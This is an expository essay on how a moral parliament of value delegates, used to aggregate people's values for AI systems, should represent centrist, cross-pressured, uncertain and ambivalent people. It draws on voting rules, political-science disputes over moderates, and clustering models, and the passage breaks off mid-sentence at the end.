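# People with mixed values in a parliament of value delegates: whole, fractional and divided representation

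## Value delegates and the people who fit none of them

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly of delegates who each represent one moral theory or value system, and who bargain and vote over what to do. Philosophers devised it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Other researchers have since extended it to groups and to the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In a parliament for a group, a value delegate usually represents a value cluster, which is a set of people whose values are similar enough for one delegate to speak for all of them. Many people don't belong to any cluster. Some hold middle positions, some side with different clusters on different questions, and some have conflicting commitments. The parliament's designer must decide how to count these people.

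### Why an AI that serves many people needs a rule for combining values

Organisations use AI models to moderate online communities and to inform decisions about organ exchange, food donation and social services. The people affected have conflicting values and disagree about what a good decision would be, but a kidney can go to only one patient. Organisations therefore need a procedure for combining many judgments into one.

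Often nobody has chosen that procedure on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a single reward model, a program that scores answers, to everyone's comparisons, and then train the AI to score well. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that this pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by an option's place in each voter's ranking and can systematically underweight minorities.

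Pooling also hides how people disagree. Suppose half of a population wants an AI to refuse a certain kind of request and the other half wants it to comply in full. The average is a cautious, partial answer that may satisfy nobody. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the general point that one moderate answer can conceal several clusters of judgment that rest on incompatible values.

Freedman's remedy is to combine preferences explicitly. Her system fits a separate model to each individual's preferences and seats some of these models as a jury. The jurors rank candidate answers, and a stated voting rule picks the winner, so people can inspect the rule and argue about it. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice. These theorems show that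 every rule for building a consistent collective ranking out of individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. In Freedman's test with simulated people, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. They meant it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. That person has no obvious way to weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities, as they could if they were unsure whether it would rain, because many moral theories reject the idea that one should always maximise expected value. Bostrom (2009) described the parliament in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, and called it a kind of metaphor. The person gives each theory a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0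 and 1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in moral egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness. The egoist delegates would get their way on most matters. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on those matters in return for a concession on something especially important to them. The person might then give part of her income to research on existential risks while otherwise living selfishly.

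Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, gave the idea its first formal treatment. In their version a credence of 40% yields 40 delegates in a chamber of 100. Before a vote the delegates negotiate: they may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, put forward new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion. Newberry and Ord's preferred decision rule is proportional chances voting, under which

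probability that an option wins = votes for that option ÷ all votes cast.

An option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance. They prefer this to majority vote for two reasons. Under majority vote a bloc with 51% of the delegates decides everything and the other 49% might as well stay at home, whereas under proportional chances every bloc keeps some chance of winning. The rule also gives large blocs a motive to compromise. Take 60 delegates who want option A and 40 who want option B, and let each bloc value its own option at 1 and the other's at 0. If each bloc votes for its favourite, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. A compromise that both blocs value at 0.8 is better for everyone, so they have reason to agree on it. Under majority vote the 60 would simply take A. (The deal has to bind, though. If the 40 vote for the compromise and the 60 go back to A, the 60 can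 expect 0.92.)

A lottery can also land on an option that almost everybody rejects. Newberry and Ord, like Bostrom before them, avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Because the parliament is imaginary, one can stipulate that the delegates never find out. Newberry and Ord say that this method keeps the protection against a tyranny of the majority, but that seems right only where there is something to bargain over. If there is no acceptable compromise and no second issue to trade against, the 60 will vote for A, and A will always win.

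Their worked case is Kira, who is choosing her dinner and divides her credence among four views.

| Moral view | Delegates | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

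Kira would order the pork pie if she followed the theory she finds most credible, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, since views with a combined 50% of her credence allow it. Newberry and Ord think that the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, while sixty strongly object to the pork pie and ten to the clams. They admit that the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict, so this is a judgment about how the bargaining would go.

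A known theoretical defect of the approach is that the parliament's majority verdicts can run in a circle. Suppose three theories each hold a third of the delegates and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Separate votes on small questions can therefore produce a series of choices when every delegate would have preferred the same alternative. Newberry and Ord note that the problem shrinks as the parliament decides more questions together, and disappears if it settles everything at once, but nobody could work out a decision of that size. People who side with different camps on different questions have the most to gain or lose from whether the parliament takes the questions one at a time.

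### From one uncertain person to a population

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built an online Moral Parliament Tool in which users choose a set of worldviews, give each a number of delegates, and pick a decision rule for dividing money among projects. The parliament can model one person. For example, a user who is equally confident in Kantian ethics and common-sense morality might give each ten delegates. The parliament can also model a group, with the delegates representing its members.

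The second reading makes some of the metaphor literal. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the tool, points out that it is odd to picture each of a person's beliefs controlling a slice of her actions, while a charity or a moral community really does consist of people who control their own resources. If they fail to agree, they can act separately. Newberry and Ord concede that the delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice if the lottery never took place, so a parliament that decides for actual people would probably have to use a real lottery or do without one.

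The largest change concerns where the seats come from. In the first reading they follow credences, which the person supplies. In the second they follow people, and someone must decide where each person counts. With *N* people and a fixed list of delegates, the general formula for delegate *k* is

seat share of *k* = (*w*₁ₖ + *w*₂ₖ + … + *w*ₙₖ) ÷ *N*,

where *w*ᵢₖ is the part of person *i*'s one unit of representation that goes to delegate *k* (the last term, *w*ₙₖ, belongs to person *N*). The formula is easy, but it leaves open how to choose the *w*'s.

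Rethink Priorities has chosen value delegates in two ways. In one, its researchers modelled the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good, using a 2019 survey that asked respondents which moral view they identified with most. About 67% named utilitarianism, so utilitarian worldviews received two thirds of the seats. The researchers acknowledge that such surveys leave out uncertainty within individuals, and the omission could be large. Suppose that, of 100 respondents, the 67 who named utilitarianism had only 60% credence in it and the other 33 had none. Utilitarianism would get 67 of 100 seats if they were allocated by favourite view, but only about 40 if they were allocated by credence.

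Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe the other way in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. They normally give each participant one delegate. For a participant torn equally between utilitarianism and the capabilities approach (which asks whether people have the freedoms and resources to flourish), they suggest one delegate for each view, and two delegates for every other participant so that everyone has equal weight. A group of six would then have twelve delegates, including one utilitarian and one capabilities delegate from the torn participant.

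This works well for someone in doubt, but less well for someone who has no doubts and fully agrees with neither camp. A person with half her credence in each of two theories thinks either might be right about everything. If she is instead certain that one camp is right about taxes and the other about family life, she cannot express that through credences in the two camps as wholes. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a ready-made list of moral theories to be too coarse for idiosyncratic outlooks, and their tool lets participants set their own positions on each dimension of value.

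One could go further and give everyone a personal delegate. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where each AI agent starts from one person's views and deliberates on that person's behalf. This largely removes the problem of fit, but it also gives up the small chamber, where a handful of delegates can bargain and outsiders can follow what they agreed. Freedman also uses models of individuals as jurors, but seats only a random selection of them. A parliament of shared delegates keeps the number of negotiators low, but represents some people badly.

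### One person between two clusters

Take a population with two clusters. People in cluster A want more redistribution of income and permissive laws on social questions, and people in cluster B want less redistribution and restrictive laws. Dana agrees with A on every economic question and with B on every social one. She is a cross-pressured person, unlike a centrist, who wants a middle position on the individual issues. The designer of the parliament could represent her in any of these ways:

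- Hard assignment counts her wholly in the cluster that fits her better, whose delegate then also uses her weight on the questions where she disagrees.
- Fractional assignment divides her one unit between the two delegates, for instance half and half, and applies the same division to every question.
- Under multiple support, she endorses both delegates, much as voters in an approval election may endorse any number of candidates.
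- Under choice by issue, she backs A's delegate on economic questions and B's on social ones.
- An inner committee gives each of her commitments a sub-delegate, lets these settle their differences first, and then casts one vote for her.
- Separately seated sub-delegates enter the common parliament themselves, each with part of her weight, and bargain there with everyone else's delegates.

### Two measures of influence

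Comparing what Dana gets from these arrangements takes two measures. The first is her agreement rate, which is the share of decisions that go the way she wants or, where a lottery decides, the average probability that a decision goes her way. The second is the effect of adding one person like her, which is how far each outcome moves towards what she wants when the parliament is run with her instead of without her. For a yes-or-no question, this is a change in probability. For a budget or a position on a scale, it is the distance the result moves.

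A person can agree with many of a parliament's decisions without having influenced any of them. Suppose cluster A has 60 members, cluster B has 40, and they disagree on all twenty questions before the parliament, ten economic and ten social. Under majority vote, A wins every time. Dana, who sides with A on the economic questions and with B on the social ones, gets the ten economic decisions she wanted, an agreement rate of 50%. Adding her to A changes its share from 60 votes out of 100 to 61 out of 101, so every decision would have been the same without her.

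Under proportional chances voting with no bargaining, Dana's arrival raises A's chance of winning each question from 60% to 60.4%. An ordinary member of A would gain 0.4 percentage points on all twenty questions. Dana gains this on the ten economic questions but loses it on the ten social ones, where the delegate who holds her seat votes against her, so her one unit of representation gives her no net gain across the agenda.

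Both measures count every decision equally, but someone who cares far more about one question than the rest would want it to weigh more. Both also depend on the decision rule, not just the seats. Clatterbuck and colleagues gave six healthcare worldviews equal representation and had them divide a COVID-19 budget. The rule that maximises the sum of the worldviews' scores put all the money into vaccine research, while a Borda vote chose vaccination outreach. Bargaining rules, which left each worldview in control of a sixth of the budget, spread the money more widely. Their allocations also changed less when the researchers altered the make-up of the parliament, because minority worldviews still controlled some of the money.

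## Who holds mixed values: centrists, cross-pressured people and the undecided

To represent people who fit no cluster, a designer first has to find out how each one fails to fit. Survey researchers often ask people a list of yes-or-no policy questions and reduce the answers to one score on a left-right scale. People with very different values can get the same score.

Take four questions. Should the government raise the minimum wage to $15? Should it abolish the minimum wage? Should it allow abortion at any stage? Should it ban all abortions? A typical member of cluster A, who favours redistribution and permissive laws, answers yes, no, yes, no. A typical member of cluster B gives the opposite answers. These four people all come out halfway between them:

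| Person | What the person thinks | Answers | Answers that match A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, a centrist | Wants a low minimum wage, and legal abortion with a time limit | No, no, no, no | 2 of 4 |
| Dana, who is cross-pressured | Wants a $15 minimum wage and a ban on abortion | Yes, no, no, yes | 2 of 4 |
| Mina, who is unsure | Has not made up her mind on either subject | Change from one survey to the next | 2 of 4 on average |
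| Omar, who has conflicting commitments | Firmly believes that society owes everyone a decent living and that people may keep what they earn, and is just as divided over abortion | Depend on which belief the wording brings to mind | 2 of 4 on average |

Carl wants outcomes that neither cluster is asking for. If the parliament averages its delegates' positions, splitting his weight between A and B serves him well, since a $15 minimum wage and no minimum wage average out at $7.50. If an evenly divided parliament holds a lottery instead, he gets $15 half the time and no minimum wage the other half, but never the low minimum wage he wants. He needs a delegate who will propose the middle option.

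Dana would dislike the average on both subjects. She needs A's delegate on wages and B's on abortion, or a delegate who shares her combination of views.

Mina may change her mind, and she needs a delegate who allows for that. The original moral parliament was meant for people like her. She can divide her credence between the two outlooks and revise it as she learns more. In the meantime, she has reason to prefer decisions the parliament can reverse.

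Omar fully accepts both principles and isn't waiting for more information. Assigning him a credence of one half in each would misdescribe him, and a delegate who picked one principle would abandon the other. He needs someone to speak for each commitment and a procedure for settling the conflict between them.

A designer who mistakes Dana for Carl will give her a delegate who presses for compromises she doesn't want. The mistake can also shift seat shares between clusters. How often this mistake would happen depends on how many people with middling scores are really centrists, and political scientists disagree about that.

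### Sorting respondents into three types

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to separate these groups with a statistical model. They drew on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, which had more than 280,000 respondents between 2012 and 2018, and on a 2010 module of the same survey that put 133 policy questions to 1,300 people. The model allows for three types of respondent:

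- Downsians, whom the researchers named after the political economist Anthony Downs, each have a position *x* on a single left-right line. The probability that a Downsian gives the conservative answer to a question is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−β(*x* − α))). Here α is the position at which both answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the question divides the people on either side of it. If β is 2, someone at α has a 50% chance of answering conservatively and someone one unit further right has an 88% chance.
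- Conversians have real opinions that the line predicts badly. Their name comes from Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that few people's opinions form an ideological whole. For each question, the model assigns one probability of a conservative answer, λ, to all Conversians alike.
- Inattentive respondents give either answer with a probability of 0.5, as if they were clicking at random.

A centrist's mixed answers should follow a pattern. Carl rejects both a $15 minimum wage and abolition, which gives him one conservative and one liberal answer, just as the line predicts for a person in the middle. The model uses such patterns to calculate how likely each respondent is to belong to each type:

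probability of type *t* = (share of type *t* × chance that type *t* gives these answers) ÷ (the sum of that product over all three types).

Fowler and colleagues used this method to estimate that 72.8% of respondents were Downsians, 20.7% Conversians and 6.5% inattentive. They concluded that many people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers hold real views in the middle of the liberal-conservative line, and that a smaller group holds views that don't fit on it.

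However, the size of the moderate group follows largely from how the researchers defined it. They labelled the middle third of the Downsians moderates, and a third of 72.8% is about 24% of all respondents. The 72.8% also includes committed liberals and conservatives, whom any left-right model fits easily. Among people with scores near the middle, the estimated probability of being a Downsian was only just above one half, and that of being a Conversian just below it. So even if the model is right, a middling score is weak evidence of whether a person is more like Carl or Dana.

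Fowler and colleagues' best check of their results used a pair of questions like Carl's. The 2010 module asked about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15, and 770 people answered both. Downsians with middling scores were much more likely than the other groups to reject both changes, as real centrists should. Answers on abortion show a similar pattern in the later surveys. Among the moderates, 63% supported a ban on late-term abortions, but only 7% wanted to make all abortions illegal.

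The Conversians in those surveys look rather like Dana. In the 2016 to 2018 data, 81% of them supported a higher minimum wage and 85% supported a ban on late-term abortions. When the researchers used two dimensions instead of a single line, the estimated share of Conversians fell. They suggested that many of these people may be liberal on economic policy and conservative on social policy.

### A line against a point

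In *"Moderates"* (2025), a critique that puts the original paper's title in quotation marks, Broockman and Lauderdale argue that the paper's model can't show how many people the left-right line describes. The model lets Downsians fall anywhere along a line but gives all Conversians the same profile of probabilities, which amounts to a single point, so more people will lie near the line than near the point, whatever their politics.

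Suppose the model's Conversians have a 90% chance of answering liberally on each of two economic questions and a 90% chance of answering conservatively on each of two social ones. Dana, who gives exactly those answers, fits the group well, because a Conversian would give them with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Eric is conservative on economics and liberal on social questions, and his views are just as firm as Dana's and just as far from the left-right line. But a Conversian would give his answers with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A centrist with even odds on every question would give them with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An inattentive respondent would be equally likely to give them, but the model estimates that such respondents are rare, so it will usually class Eric as a centrist.

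Broockman and Lauderdale found this in simulated data. They generated 2,500 respondents with views on two correlated dimensions, which one can think of as economic and social issues, and ran the model on their answers to 100 questions. It labelled people in one of the mixed corners Conversians and people in the opposite corner Downsians. The Downsians came out as moderates because the middle of the line was nearest to them. In the real surveys, too, the Conversians formed a narrow cluster away from the line. That cluster leaned conservative in some years and liberal in others, which would be strange if they were a stable kind of voter.

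Their main simulation had 15 issue domains with five questions each, and three populations of 5,000 people. In the first population, a person's views in each domain were unrelated to her views in the others. In the second, left-right ideology determined half of the variation in every domain, and in the third, it determined all of the variation. In every population, a third of the individual views were moderate.

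| Role of ideology in the simulated population | Classed as Downsian | Classed as Conversian | Classed as moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Determines half of the variation | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Determines all of it | 94% | 6% | 18% |

The moderates are a subset of the Downsians. People with no left-right ideology were more than twice as likely to be labelled moderate as people whose views followed it completely. Across the three populations, the model labelled about 4,300 people moderate, and about 2,200 of them (51%) had no left-right ideology.

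Fowler and colleagues wrote that the model was unlikely to class an idiosyncratic set of answers as Downsian, and their simulations accurately recovered the share of each type. Broockman and Lauderdale respond that those simulations used data generated by the model itself, so they couldn't show what happens when non-ideological people differ from one another.

Nobody knows how many Americans the model misclassifies, because the real population may not resemble the simulated one. In a test closer to the actual surveys, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial data sets with the same size and the same correlations between questions as the originals, but drew every respondent from a single process, so that no separate types existed. The model still classified about the same share of respondents as Downsians. Since it would have produced a figure near 73% whether or not the three types existed,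 there is good reason to stop relying on that figure. The test doesn't show, however, that the people with middling scores are mostly cross-pressured.

The two-dimensional version of the model doesn't settle the matter either. Fowler's group took its smaller share of Conversians as a sign that public opinion is more structured than their first count implied. Broockman and Lauderdale see the same flaw on a larger scale, because the model now allows Downsians a whole plane of positions but still has only one point for Conversians. Fowler's group does not appear to have published a reply.

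### Graded questions and repeated surveys

A yes-or-no question can't record a moderate opinion, because it groups moderates with everyone else who gives the same answer. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) gave respondents a seven-point scale of concrete policies on each of twelve issues, including health care, guns, immigration and abortion. Points 3 and 5 matched the typical Democratic and Republican positions. Point 4 lay between the parties and usually described the status quo, while points 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than the positions of almost everyone in Congress.

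On the typical issue, 18% chose the policy between the parties, and about 45% chose one of the four outer positions. Broockman also gave the respondents a standard left-right score from a separate set of yes-or-no questions. Respondents with middling scores were no more likely to choose moderate policies than those with extreme scores. Their scores were middling because they supported liberal policies on some issues and conservative ones on others.

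Fowler's group suggested that inattentive respondents might account for the apparent extremism in the middle. The worry is reasonable, because someone who clicks at random on a seven-point scale lands on an outer position 57% of the time and on the middle only 14%. But even if one respondent in five did this, the shares among the rest would still be about 42% for the outer positions and 19% for the middle.

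Broockman asked 515 of the respondents the same questions again some weeks later. Answers to the same question correlated at 0.56 on average, whereas answers to different questions correlated at only 0.13. People seem to have lasting views on particular issues that their general ideology doesn't predict. If they were making noisy guesses based on a single ideology, the two correlations should have been similar.

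Fowler and colleagues found that Downsians with middling scores held fewer extreme positions than liberals or conservatives. But they counted a position as extreme if fewer than 35% of respondents held it, and an unpopular position need not be far from the middle. Broockman's scale also has a weakness, because its middle is whatever lay between two American parties at the time. He thought it was too soon to overturn the accepted view based on one sample and one set of new questions.

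Other studies that Broockman and Lauderdale cite also find less ideology than Fowler's figure of 73% suggests. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan estimated that left-right ideology accounts for about a quarter of the stable variation in opinions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney concluded that between 20% and 40% of people hold stable ideological views. These percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable with Fowler's.

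Panel data, in which the same people answer the same questions several times, could settle much of the dispute if the questions also offered graded options. Broockman and Lauderdale split an answer into three parts:

answer = what the person's ideology predicts + a lasting personal deviation on this issue + a deviation that changes from one survey to the next.

A conservative who supports abortion rights might have misread the question, or might mean it. One survey can't show which, but if she gives the same answer in repeated surveys, she probably means it. With enough questions, researchers could estimate the three parts for each person. Dana's lasting deviations would be large, Carl would keep choosing middle options, and Mina's answers would mostly vary from one survey to the next. According to Broockman and Lauderdale, researchers could feasibly collect such a data set, but none is available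 yet. Until one is, a designer who computes membership weights from a single round of yes-or-no answers risks treating Dana and Carl as the same kind of person.

### Why a moderate delegate can serve cross-pressured people badly

Giving people with middling scores a moderate delegate can go wrong. *The Delegate Paradox* (Ahler and Broockman, 2018) shows how, using five real constituents of Adam Schiff, a Democratic member of Congress. Each constituent took the liberal side on three or four of five bills, so all of them scored slightly left of centre. But they departed from the liberal side on different bills, and a majority of the five took the liberal side on each bill. Schiff voted for all five bills, siding with that majority each time, so he looked more extreme than any of the five constituents.

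Schiff's votes matched the constituents' wishes in 18 of the 25 pairs of voter and bill, or 72%. A hypothetical moderate who opposed one of the bills, the economic stimulus, would have had a score much closer to theirs, but she would have gone against three of the five constituents on that bill, and her agreement rate would have been 17 out of 25, or 68%. (Ahler and Broockman print 64%, but the votes in their table give 68%.) No single set of votes could have beaten Schiff's rate, since he sided with the majority on every bill.

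Ahler and Broockman found the same pattern in six years of survey data on House districts. Representatives who followed the local majority on every issue would still have looked more polarised than their constituents. *What Would Delegates Do?* (2019), a later response, adds that such delegates are much more extreme than the median voter in districts that lean left or right, but not in evenly divided ones. A value cluster is by definition lopsided on most questions, so the paradox is likely to arise in a parliament of value delegates.

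Voters seem to care more about particular issues than about overall ideology. In one experiment that accompanied the study, people chose between a candidate who shared their views on particular issues and one who was closer to them in overall ideology. Ahler told Newswise, a press-release service, that they picked the candidate who shared their views on the issues nearly 70% of the time.

A newer experiment helps explain why moving to the centre satisfies so few people. In *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?*, Broockman and Kalla (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, showing 6,000 respondents hypothetical presidential candidates with randomly varied policy positions. Candidates gained votes by moving towards the other party on issues where their own party's position was unpopular. Where most people supported the party's position, the same move gained them no votes or lost them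 some. Each shift won some voters and lost others, so the overall effect was small even though people were voting on the issues. Morris (2026), in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation*, puts the average gain at one to two percentage points.

Similarly, if 60 of a value delegate's 100 constituents support her position on a question and 40 oppose it, moving towards the other side may please the 40 but will disappoint the 60, even if all 100 have middling scores.

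Morris reads the same experiment as evidence against a large bloc of centrists. Outside the Beltway's *On the "Moderates" in the "Middle"* quotes him noting that fewer than 10% of respondents held ideologically consistent positions on five random issues. This shows that most people are mixed, but not in what way, because a centrist's answers can also fall on different sides.

His other evidence comes from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked thousands of Americans what their ideal political party would stand for and had a language model sort the replies into five groups. Only 8% of self-described moderates gave replies that the model put in the moderate group, compared with 7% of all respondents. The rest described parties of the left or right, or parties concerned mainly with the cost of living or with a broken political system. As Morris acknowledges, many people may call themselves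 moderate to say that they aren't extremists or that they dislike partisan conflict. Someone can also want cheaper groceries and hold centrist views on everything else, so the 8% figure is better evidence about the label "moderate" than about people's positions.

### Uncertainty and ambivalence

Panel data would distinguish Carl from Dana, but might not distinguish Mina from Omar. Mina's and Omar's answers both change from one survey to the next, Mina's because she hasn't formed a view and Omar's because each question reminds him of a different conviction. In a poll by Strength In Numbers, Morris's newsletter, 51% of American adults gave contradictory answers on immigration. Some may be torn between compassion and order, and others may never have thought about the subject.

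Stanley Feldman and John Zaller studied this kind of conflict in *The Political Culture of Ambivalence* (1992), using interviews in which Americans explained their opinions about the welfare state in their own words. Many people gave reasons on both sides. Supporters of welfare programmes were more conflicted than opponents, because they also tended to believe in individual responsibility and limited government. Their views were inconsistent because they, like Omar, held two values that conflict on this subject.

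Michael Alvarez and John Brehm looked for a statistical way to tell ambivalence from uncertainty. Learning more should make a person's answers more predictable if she is merely uncertain, but it won't remove a conflict between two firm values and may even sharpen it. In *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995), they used a model in which a person's characteristics could affect how predictable her answers were, and found that people whose core values conflicted over abortion gave less predictable answers. In later work on racial policy, better-informed people answered more predictably, which suggested uncertainty instead. The same person could therefore be ambivalent about one question and uncertain about another.

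A designer could apply the same test to individuals by giving them relevant information and time to think, then asking again. If Mina's answers settle, her delegates should change to match. If Omar's don't, further questioning is unlikely to help, and the parliament will have to represent both of his commitments.

Some people may have nothing to represent yet. A contributor to Boston Review reports that many seemingly moderate survey respondents score at the midpoint only because their answers contain no ideological content. Dividing such a person's weight equally between A and B would credit her with two half-commitments she doesn't have.

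### Opinions about policy and underlying values

All of these findings concern Americans' opinions about policy, but a parliament of value delegates has to be based on what people value, ideally after they have thought about it. People with the same opinion can have different values. Two people may both want a $15 minimum wage, one because she thinks it would make poor people happier and the other because she thinks employers owe their workers a fair share. They would give the same answer in a survey but might disagree about what an AI should do in a case that no survey mentioned. Two people with the same values may also disagree about the minimum wage because only one of them expects it to destroy jobs. So the percentages in this dispute can't be used to estimate how many people in a parliament would resemble Carl or Dana.

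Whether a person counts as cross-pressured also depends on which clusters the designer started with. Dana's support for both economic redistribution and restrictive social laws cuts across the American parties, but it is close to a long tradition of Catholic social thought, whose followers would not consider these views mixed. If her views come from a single outlook like this, she has no inner conflict to settle, and dividing her between A and B would misrepresent her. She lacks a delegate of her own, and whether she gets one depends on how many others share her outlook and how finely the designer draws the clusters.

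## Estimating how far a person belongs to each cluster

A designer who wants to divide people's weight among delegates needs a set of membership weights for each person. Few people could supply these themselves, so the designer has to estimate them from answers to survey questions or from choices between an AI's replies. A statistical model may then report that someone is "60% in cluster A", but the figure can mean three things:

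- The probability that she is a pure A. She belongs wholly to one cluster, and the researcher is 60% sure that it is A.
- The degree to which she shares A's values. Her outlook lies between the two clusters, somewhat closer to A's.
- The share of situations in which she sides with A. She takes A's side in six cases out of ten and B's in the other four.

The probability reflects what the researcher doesn't yet know, so more answers should push it towards 0 or 100%. A degree or a share describes the person herself, and more answers only make the estimate more precise. (A credence is something else again. If Mina is 60% confident in A's outlook, the doubt is hers and not the researcher's.)

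### One cluster for each person

A finite mixture model, such as Fowler and colleagues' model with three types of respondent, assumes that the population consists of several clusters and that every person belongs to exactly one. The probability that a person belongs to a cluster, given her answers, is called the posterior. The formula Fowler and colleagues used for their types gives this probability, which is higher for larger clusters and for clusters whose members are more likely to give those answers.

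Researchers seldom know the clusters' profiles in advance, so they often estimate them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from guessed profiles and computes everyone's posteriors. It then re-estimates each profile from all the answers, weighted by those posteriors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

*Fair Model-Based Clustering* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the posterior a soft assignment, and derives a hard assignment by picking the cluster with the highest posterior. "Soft assignment" is a standard term, but it can mislead a designer of a parliament because it suggests that the person is divided between clusters, while the model assumes that she belongs to only one.

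Such a model can also fail to identify the people in the middle. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart distinguished materialists, who put order and stable prices first, from postmaterialists, who care more about free speech and having a say. He also described a mixed group. *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016) reports the results of fitting two established mixture models to data on people's political goals. Both models produced two materialist clusters and one postmaterialist cluster, but no mixed one.

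### Six yeses out of ten

In an example with ten questions, members of A say yes to each with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.2. Nora says yes to six and no to four.

If she must be a pure A or a pure B, and both are equally likely at the start, the odds on A begin at 1 to 1. Each yes multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each no divides them by 4. Her six yeses and four noes bring the odds to 4⁶ ÷ 4⁴ = 16 to 1, so the posterior probability that she is a pure A is 16/17, or about 94%.

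If she can instead belong partly to each cluster, with degree *g* in A and 1 − *g* in B, she says yes with probability

0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.2 + 0.6*g*.

This equals 0.6, the proportion of her answers that were yes, when *g* is 0.67.

| Answers | Posterior for A | Degree of membership in A |
|---|---|---|
| 6 yes out of 10 | 94% | 0.67 |
| 8 yes out of 10 | 99.98% | 1.00 |
| 51 yes out of 100 | 94% | 0.52 |
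| 60 yes out of 100 | Almost 100% | 0.67 |

The posterior depends on how many more times a person says yes than no, while the degree of membership depends on the proportion of yes answers. If Nora says yes to 60 of 100 questions, the odds on A are 4²⁰ to 1, or more than a trillion to one, but her degree of membership is still 0.67. Someone who says yes to 51 of 100 is almost exactly halfway between the clusters, yet has the same 94% posterior that Nora had after ten questions. So as answers accumulate, a "soft" assignment ends up putting nearly all of a person's weight on one cluster.

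Nora can have a posterior near 100% for A without resembling its members. Fewer than one pure A in 100,000 would say yes 60 times or fewer out of 100. Her posterior is high because a pure B would be far less likely than a pure A to give her answers, and the model includes only these two clusters. If enough people answered as she does, the researcher could add a third cluster, which would then need its own delegate.

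Using posteriors as membership weights would also change the seat shares. Suppose 100 people all have Nora's 60% chance of saying yes to each question. Their posteriors would give A about 72 of their 100 seats on average after ten questions and about 98 after 100 questions, although nobody's values had changed. Their estimated degrees of membership would give A about 67 seats in both cases. After 100 questions, a person exactly halfway between the clusters has a 76% probability of having a posterior above 99% for one of them, and chance determines which one.

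Posterior probabilities are appropriate if each person belongs wholly to one cluster, because their average then estimates the size of each cluster. If people can lie between clusters, the designer should use degrees of membership, but these need a lot of data. After ten questions, the standard error of Nora's 0.67 is about 0.26, so she could plausibly be anywhere from mostly B to wholly A. After 100 questions, the standard error is about 0.08.

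### One cluster for each answer

A mixed-membership model attaches a cluster to each answer instead of to the person. Every time someone answers a question, chance first picks a cluster according to her membership weights, and she then answers as a member of that cluster would. With two clusters, the models give these probabilities for everything a person said:

finite mixture = π × (A's probabilities for all her answers, multiplied together) + (1 − π) × (the same product for B)

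mixed membership = the product, over all her answers, of [*g* × A's probability for that answer + (1 − *g*) × B's probability for it]

Here π is A's share of the population and *g* is the person's own weight on A. The best estimate of Nora's *g* is again 0.67. With that weight, each of her six yeses has an 89% probability of coming from A and each of her four noes has a 33% probability, for an average of 67%.

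*Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Mixture of Products of Multinomial Distributions* (2024) describes the Grade of Membership model, which gives each respondent a set of weights over several political profiles. It cites a 2012 study by Gross and Manrique-Vallier as an application of the model to political ideology. *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data* (2015) applies a similar model to people's rankings of public policies and finds that regular churchgoers had a much higher average membership in one subgroup. The 2015 paper plausibly argues that mixed-membership models describe a population more richly than earlier mixture models, but a richer description doesn't necessarily predict people's answers better.

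A share also doesn't show which situations it applies to. Suppose Dana answers ten economic and ten social questions like Nora's, and says yes to eight of the economic ones and two of the social ones. That is ten yeses out of 20, so her estimated weight on A is 0.5, and the model predicts a 50% chance that she says yes to the next question, whatever its subject. With separate estimates, her weight on A would be 1 for economic questions, where the model would predict a yes with probability 0.8, and 0 for social questions, where it would predict a yes with probability 0.2.

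The model also treats each answer as an independent random draw, so it predicts that Dana would switch sides quite often if she were asked the same question again. She wouldn't, because her views are firm. The model fits Omar better, because his answer depends on which of his two commitments the wording brings to mind.

### A point between prototypes

The third kind of model gives each person a fixed position somewhere between the clusters. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, built a system of this kind for learning what different users want from an AI. They began with the ideal point model from psychology, in which a person has a favourite position in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever of two answers lies closer to it. PAL places that position at

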